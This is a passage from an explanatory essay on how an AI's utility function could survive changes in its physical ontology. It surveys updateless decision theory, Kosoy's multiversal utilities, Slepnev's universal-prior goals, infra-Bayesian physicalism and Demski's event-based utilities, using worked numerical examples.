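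Branching is a hard case for the test about growing up with the truth. Children who had always known that the universe branches might grow up wanting variety among their successors, or might think of branches just as we think of chances. Both attitudes seem natural, and we can't use the test to choose between them.

### How serious is this for people?

The size of a change in ontology is a poor guide to its effect on what people want. Quantum mechanics changes physics students' picture of the world more than almost any other subject could, but they seldom change their taste in art or lose interest in sex after learning it. People who stop believing in an all-powerful and good creator, however, sometimes change their goals a great deal.

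Dai doesn't count loss of faith as a severe ontological crisis, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and matter is very similar to the same world without gods, and both are quite unlike a world of particles. One reader of his post objects that it is harder to learn that something doesn't exist than to learn that it isn't fundamental. Heat still exists as the motion of particles, but for someone who stops believing in God, nothing remains to fill God's role.

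Another reader considers a believer who always puts avoiding God's displeasure first. While she believes, her other preferences matter only when God would be equally pleased with both options, or when she is guessing what he wants. Once she stops believing, those preferences decide everything. Removing a single item from her ontology may therefore change almost all her choices.

Such a crisis can be brief. A third reader describes being depressed for two weeks after giving up the idea that the universe has a meaning, then enjoying life more than before. Dai takes seriously the possibility that there is no good way to translate human values into physics. Our everyday ontology is an accident of evolution, and people who dislike arbitrary moral choices may find no translation principled enough to accept.

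A sceptic in *When is a fetus or baby capable of feeling pain* replies that people today have no complicated ontological problems that lack clear solutions. On this view, people disagree about abortion because they think that being a person has an essence, and they can simply stop thinking so. But that doesn't seem to settle the disagreement, because people who reject a sharp line between persons and everything else still disagree about how much the pain of a fetus or a chimpanzee matters.

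These are anecdotes and arguments, not measurements. The physics students don't show that translation is easy, because they may never have translated anything. They can go on valuing friends, music and food in everyday terms and use quantum mechanics only in the laboratory. Most of what they value would also have to exist under any physics that fits our observations. The would-be astronaut's preference for a mixture of careers is more vulnerable because it is about the branches themselves. If she becomes convinced that there is only one history, she will no longer believe that such a mixture is possible.

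## Can one utility function cover theories nobody has thought of yet?

A joint utility function needs a column for every physical theory. The would-be astronaut can add a group for "some other theory", but she can't fill in its column, because she doesn't know what careers or people would be under laws nobody has described. A physicist in 1850 who listed his preferences under every theory he knew would have had no entry for quantum mechanics.

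A person can add a column when she meets a new theory, but someone who builds an AI may have to fix its goal in advance. Most proposals for doing without a list of theories come from AI researchers. A good test of each proposal is whether it can express a preference of the form "A if physics is classical, B if it is quantum". Clara, for example, wants to be an astronaut in a single history and a philosopher in a branching universe.

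### Laws as programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai treats a universe as a computer program. The program contains the laws and starting conditions, and running it produces an execution history, a record of everything that happens. At some points the program calls the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, passes in what the agent has observed, and continues with whatever the agent decides.

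The agent's utility function assigns a number to a whole vector of histories ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, ...⟩, one for each program P₁, P₂, P₃, ... that the agent cares about. If these include all possible programs, they include laws that no physicist has thought of.

Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs would have the histories E if the agent responded to input X with output Y. The agent chooses the Y with the highest value of

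EU(Y) = the sum over all E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

M represents uncertainty about mathematics, like our uncertainty about a distant digit of π. What a program does is a mathematical fact, but the agent can't run every program to find out. M doesn't contain the agent's credence in each theory.

That credence is part of U. If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, U is a weighted sum:

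U = w₁ × u₁(E₁) + w₂ × u₂(E₂) + ...

Each weight is the product of a credence and a scale factor, so Iris and Vera would have the same U. For Clara, suppose P₁ has a single history and P₂ branches. Then u₁ is 1 if she is an astronaut in E₁ and 0 otherwise, and u₂ is the total Born weight of the branches in E₂ where she is a philosopher.

In an example from a LessWrong discussion of Dai's proposal, someone's preferences depend on more than one program. She cares about how much chocolate she gets in P₁ and P₂, and she might value the total or the product of the two amounts.

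| Pieces in P₁ and P₂ | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Even chance of "1 and 1" or "3 and 3" | 4 | 5 |
| Even chance of "1 and 3" or "3 and 1" | 4 | 3 |

If she values the total, she chooses like someone who has credence 0.5 in each of two possible worlds and wants as much chocolate as she can get. The expected amount is then always half the total.

If she values the product, we can't write her utility as the sum of a value for P₁ and a value for P₂. The two gambles in the table each give an even chance of one or three pieces in P₁, and the same in P₂. Any such sum would therefore make them equally good, but she prefers the gamble in which the amounts match.

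Dai's framework also provides a utility function for the hedger, who wanted each of her two ambitions to succeed under one of the theories. Utilities for single worlds could not represent this wish, but a function on vectors can, by taking the value 1 if her careers in E₁ and E₂ differ and 0 if they are the same.

Whether such a wish makes sense depends partly on which universes exist. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should assume Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. He argues that we can't rule this out, and that we might care about mathematical structures even if they don't exist physically. If the Level IV multiverse exists, someone who values the product is comparing two real amounts of chocolate, but if only one program is real, she is comparing the chocolate that exists with chocolate that would have existed under other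 laws.

### Caring about universes one does not live in

An ordinary agent that learns which theory is true stops considering the others. An updateless agent keeps every program in its calculation, but it can ignore any program that its present choice doesn't affect. Suppose physicists announce that there is a single history, and that this announcement could occur only in P₁. Clara's response then affects only E₁, so she becomes an astronaut, as she would if she had updated.

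The two kinds of agent differ if someone can predict their choices. Dai discusses a case called counterfactual mugging, in which a coin toss determines what happens, but we can use physics in place of the coin. An agent has $100. If there is one history, a stranger asks for the money. If the universe branches, a reliable predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid the stranger. Suppose that the two programs have equal weight and that utility equals money:

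- Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050
- Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

The updateless agent pays even after learning that there is only one history and that nobody will receive the $10,000, because paying was the better plan before it knew the physics. But someone whose preferences about branching apply only if she lives in a branching universe has no reason to pay once she knows that her universe doesn't branch.

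A designer who isn't sure which values an AI should have might give it several sets, each tied to a different program. Some of these values may be "nosy", meaning that they also concern what happens in the other programs. Suppose Clara's single-history values have weight 0.4 and her branching values have weight 0.6. Suppose also that the branching values favour philosophy in P₁, at 0.8 of their usual strength. In P₁, philosophy then counts for 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and being an astronaut for 0.4. She would become a philosopher whatever the physics, so her preference would no longer be conditional.

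Dai leaves two major problems open: how to reason about uncertain mathematics and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. Although U covers every program, someone still has to specify what counts as a philosopher in a program whose basic objects are unfamiliar.

### Looking for one ontology in every universe

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy addresses the translation problem in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. She proposes that designers use one fixed ontology to describe what is good, and that the agent look for this ontology in whatever universe it inhabits. Her example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either full or empty and change according to a simple rule. Some small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. An agent that lives in the grid and likes gliders could count them at each moment and add up the counts, giving later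 counts less weight.

To extend this goal to other universes, Kosoy represents every universe as an endless string of 0s and 1s. She fixes an encoding that turns any string into a history of the grid, including histories that break the rule. The utility function adds value for gliders in the cells that obey the rule and subtracts value for the cells that don't.

The agent averages this utility over all strings, weighted by the Solomonoff measure. We can picture this measure by feeding random bits to a computer that can run any program. The probability of feeding in a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so universes that short programs can generate get the most weight.

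Suppose that program P generates a description of our universe, and that a short program h extracts the cells of a Game of Life running on somebody's laptop. Running P and then h is also a program, and it outputs a history of the grid with gliders in it. If h has 20 bits, this program has about a millionth of the weight of P. The agent therefore cares about the gliders on the laptop, although nobody told it about laptops or quantum fields. A program could also read gliders into a cloud of dust, but it would have to contain most of the pattern itself, which would make it so long that its weight would be negligible.

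In *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), Kosoy explains what such an agent does once its observations support a particular physical theory. It can't apply its utility function directly to the theory's descriptions, because the two may use different encodings. Instead, it adds up the following quantity over many short programs h:

2^(−length of h) × the expected utility, under the theory, of the universe as re-encoded by h

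If some short program turns the theory's objects into the objects the agent cares about, that program contributes most to the sum. De Blanc's agent must find the best pair of maps between two ontologies, whereas Kosoy's uses every map and gives simpler ones more weight. Weighting by simplicity doesn't help when two maps are equally simple. For example, in the five-square corridor, translating the middle square as old square 2 should take about as many bits as translating it as old square 3.

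Clara's designers could write one function that rewards single-history universes in which she is an astronaut and another that rewards branching universes in which she is a philosopher. Clara would maximise a weighted sum of the two. Under unfamiliar laws, she would look for anything that behaves like either kind of universe.

But this changes what Clara's condition means. A computer in a branching universe can simulate a single history in which she is an astronaut, and the agent would count that simulation just as it counts the gliders on the laptop. Clara, as first described, doesn't care about single histories if the universe branches, but the agent would want both to make her a philosopher and to run simulations of her as an astronaut.

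### What the choice of programming language decides

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the Solomonoff measure does too. Kosoy shows that replacing one encoding with another changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that converts between them. She considers this effect minor, like that of the choice of language in ordinary uses of the measure.

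A commenter objects that the ordinary uses concern prediction, where a factor of 2ᴷ causes at most K errors before the evidence corrects it. No evidence corrects a utility function in this way. If switching languages made the program for branching physics ten bits shorter and left the one for classical physics unchanged, the weight of branching would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. By comparison, the would-be astronaut's estimates of her scale factor ranged only from 0.65 to 5.

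Another commenter asks how we could know which language is the right one. Kosoy answers that we can treat only the product of the utility function and the measure as meaningful, so changing the language amounts to changing the utility function. This answer is consistent, and it uses the same product of belief and care that made Iris and Vera indistinguishable. But it means that designers who choose a language also choose how much is at stake under theories they have never heard of.

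The measure also affects how much the agent cares about different times. A universe that begins at a later moment of our history is another string, and the program that generates it has to specify that moment. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, while a typical number of that size takes about 330 bits to describe, so the agent cares far more about what happens 10¹⁰⁰ seconds from the beginning than at most other times of that order. The commenter who asked about the right language also doubts that we should care about times in proportion to how easily we can name them. Kosoy thinks some penalty of this kind is necessary, because without it, brains that form by chance in remote parts of the universe would dominate the agent's utility.

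The utility function must also have an upper and a lower limit. Without these limits, the average would almost always diverge, because programs of *n* bits can produce numbers that grow faster with *n* than any computable function, while their weights shrink only as 2⁻ⁿ.

Finally, the measure excludes universes that no program can generate. Suppose we found an alien device that seemed to tell correctly whether any given program would ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Kosoy would still prefer the hypothesis that the device searches for proofs in some powerful mathematical theory, since all our tests would fit that too. The commenter who questioned the weighting of times replies that we could eventually rule out every simple theory of this kind. He would want much stronger arguments before building an AI that can never believe in an uncomputable universe, because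 the AI might be unable to correct the mistake.

### Changing the universal prior

Vladimir Slepnev proposed a simpler goal in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011). Slepnev suggested choosing a string that describes, for example, the shape of a paperclip, and asking an updateless agent to make that string as probable as possible under the universal prior. This prior is Solomonoff's distribution applied to finite strings, so a string's probability depends on how many programs produce it and how short they are.

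The agent can affect a mathematical quantity because some of the programs that define the prior simulate our universe, including the agent, and then output a description of some part of it. If the agent would fill the world with paperclips, more of these programs output the string. The designers therefore don't need to know the laws of physics.

Goals of this kind need not split into a separate value for each universe, just as the product of two amounts of chocolate doesn't split into a separate value for each amount. Slepnev's example is an agent that minimises |P(A) − P(B)|, where A describes a paperclip and B a staple. The agent tries to balance the two across all programs, so it might make staples in our universe because other universes have too many paperclips.

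For Clara, we could choose one string that describes a classical universe in which she is an astronaut and another that describes a branching universe in which she is a philosopher. But the agent could make both strings more probable by filling hard disks with copies of them, regardless of the physics or Clara's career.

One reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that the quantum state of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored on it. Another replied that a fairly short program converts one into the other. The first reader doubted this and suggested trying to extract the memory of a computer built inside the Game of Life. It might take more bits to find and interpret the memory than to specify the universe and the string together. In that case, programs that simply print the string would account for nearly all of the string's probability. The agent would still have a reason to act,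 because it can influence only the other programs.

Slepnev warns against using his method. Well-meaning people might work out which descriptions of a brain correspond to happiness and ask an AI to make those more probable. Even if this worked, we would lose many other things that people value.

### Valuing computations instead of physical states

Kosoy and Appel propose in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that the utility function should be defined over the computations a universe runs. A diamond maximiser, for instance, would care whether the universe runs a simulation of physics in which there are diamonds. Each hypothesis can have its own set of physical states, but the utility function doesn't refer to them, so the agent keeps its goal when its physical theory changes.

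The agent needs a way to tell which computations a universe runs. Suppose it doesn't know whether a certain program outputs 0 or 1. If the physical world would look different depending on the answer, the program must be running somewhere. If the world would look the same, there is no sign of the program. In intermediate cases, we can compare the probabilities of what the agent would see under each answer. For example, suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The two distributions share 0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.3.

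Covering theories nobody has thought of yet requires a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probabilities don't express, so the agent works with a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by the distribution under which it does worst. With a single distribution, the method would imply that almost every program is always running.

Designers still have to choose the physics in which they define their goal. Kosoy and Appel mention that we could define diamond by its properties in classical physics or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. These definitions might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

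"Astronaut if classical, philosopher if quantum" would become a preference for classical simulations with an astronaut and quantum simulations with a philosopher. A universe can run both, so the theories no longer exclude each other, as in Kosoy's earlier proposal. Kosoy and Appel also let the best history the universe runs determine the agent's utility. If Clara's two careers are equally good in their own kinds of universe, a single simulation of her as an astronaut would satisfy her completely, and her actual career in a branching universe would not matter. Collapse theories are a further difficulty because they involve chance, and Kosoy and Appel had no method for goals defined in a physics with chance.

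The most serious objection is to the framework's monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. This makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, and death the worst outcome for an agent that cares only about its own experiences. The lover of equality violates the principle if she prefers a universe that runs only an astronaut's life to one that runs both an astronaut's and a philosopher's. Anyone who would rather not exist than be tortured also violates it.

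Kosoy and Appel admit that such preferences seem coherent. They think the most likely explanation is that people don't fully think of themselves as part of the physical world, but they also consider whether the framework may be wrong or whether we should accept its conclusions. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

### Quantum mechanics in this framework

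*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) applies the approach to an agent that measures a quantum system and records the results on a tape. The agent and the quantum system together follow the Schrödinger equation, with no collapse. The article assumes the Born rule for each possible measurement of the combined system, but nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated. The aim is to determine which copies of the agent the universe runs.

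More than one copy can run, so the article describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, though the copies don't correspond exactly to Everett's branches with their Born weights. The article proves that probably no copy sees an outcome with a low Born weight, and that at least one copy almost certainly sees an outcome with a weight close to 1.

In the long run, this agent behaves much like someone who believes in collapse. The best policy for a believer in collapse also gives this agent nearly the lowest possible average loss, provided the agent makes a long series of choices, its losses add up, and it can always get from any situation to any other.

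The would-be astronaut's coin is different because it decides her career permanently. In such cases, the agent typically gives better branches more weight than the Born rule does, so it would tend to value the coin above the average of the two careers, even if it didn't value variety. Deutsch and Wallace's theorem rules this out, but it starts from a single set of branches with known weights, whereas this agent starts from a set of probability distributions over which copies exist.

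### Doing without complete worlds

All these proposals assign utility to something complete, such as a vector of histories, a string or the full set of computations that a universe runs. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski instead assigns utility directly to events such as "the room is warm", as Jeffrey does. He adds that these events need not be made up of complete worlds, since we might always be able to describe an event in more detail.

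Demski also wants to allow preferences that no computer could evaluate from a complete history. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. We can write its history as a string with a 1 for the day it pushes the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads the string will find the 1 if there is one, but will search forever if the string contains only 0s.

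The agent can still have an expectation about the event. Suppose it initially assigns probability 0.5 to never pushing the button, 0.25 to pushing it on the first day, 0.125 to pushing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a push, the probability of "never" is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and the expected utility is about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 0.8 and the expected utility is −6. The agent can easily calculate these values and conclude that it should push the button immediately.

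In a review of the post, Kosoy agrees that tying utility to microscopic physics is a mistake, but she doesn't think Demski's alternative solves the problem. He would have to specify what language the propositions are in and how observations change their utilities, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves sensibly. She also doesn't think he needs to give up utility functions, since infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps them and can handle changes of ontology, if one accepts the monotonicity principle.

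Kosoy's other objection is that expectations about events can be just as hard to compute. Suppose somebody picks a program at random and pushes the button on day *n* if and only if the program stops after *n* steps. We can easily simulate this process for any number of days. But the probability that anyone ever pushes the button is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program stops, and no program can compute it. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy had instead proposed to rule out preferences like the one about the button. The later someone pushes it, the closer the history is to one in which nobody does, and she requires that the limit of any such series of histories be no worse than the histories that approach it. Demski is reluctant to rule out such preferences because people might have some of them.

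Clara's preference is easy to write in Demski's terms. She assigns utility 1 to "there is one history and I am an astronaut" and to "the universe branches and I am a philosopher". She can also assign a utility, perhaps 0.8, to "some other theory is true and I am an astronaut" without knowing what the other theories are.

Suppose a physicist describes one of these theories to her. She judges that being an astronaut in such a universe would be worth only 0.2, and she gives the theory half of the credence she had reserved for unknown ones. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, being an astronaut under the remaining unknown theories must be worth 1.4, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.8. Since 1.4 is higher than her utility for getting the career she wants under either theory she knows, she will probably decide that the 0.8 was too high. The rule requires her utilities to be consistent, but she has to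 decide which of them to change.
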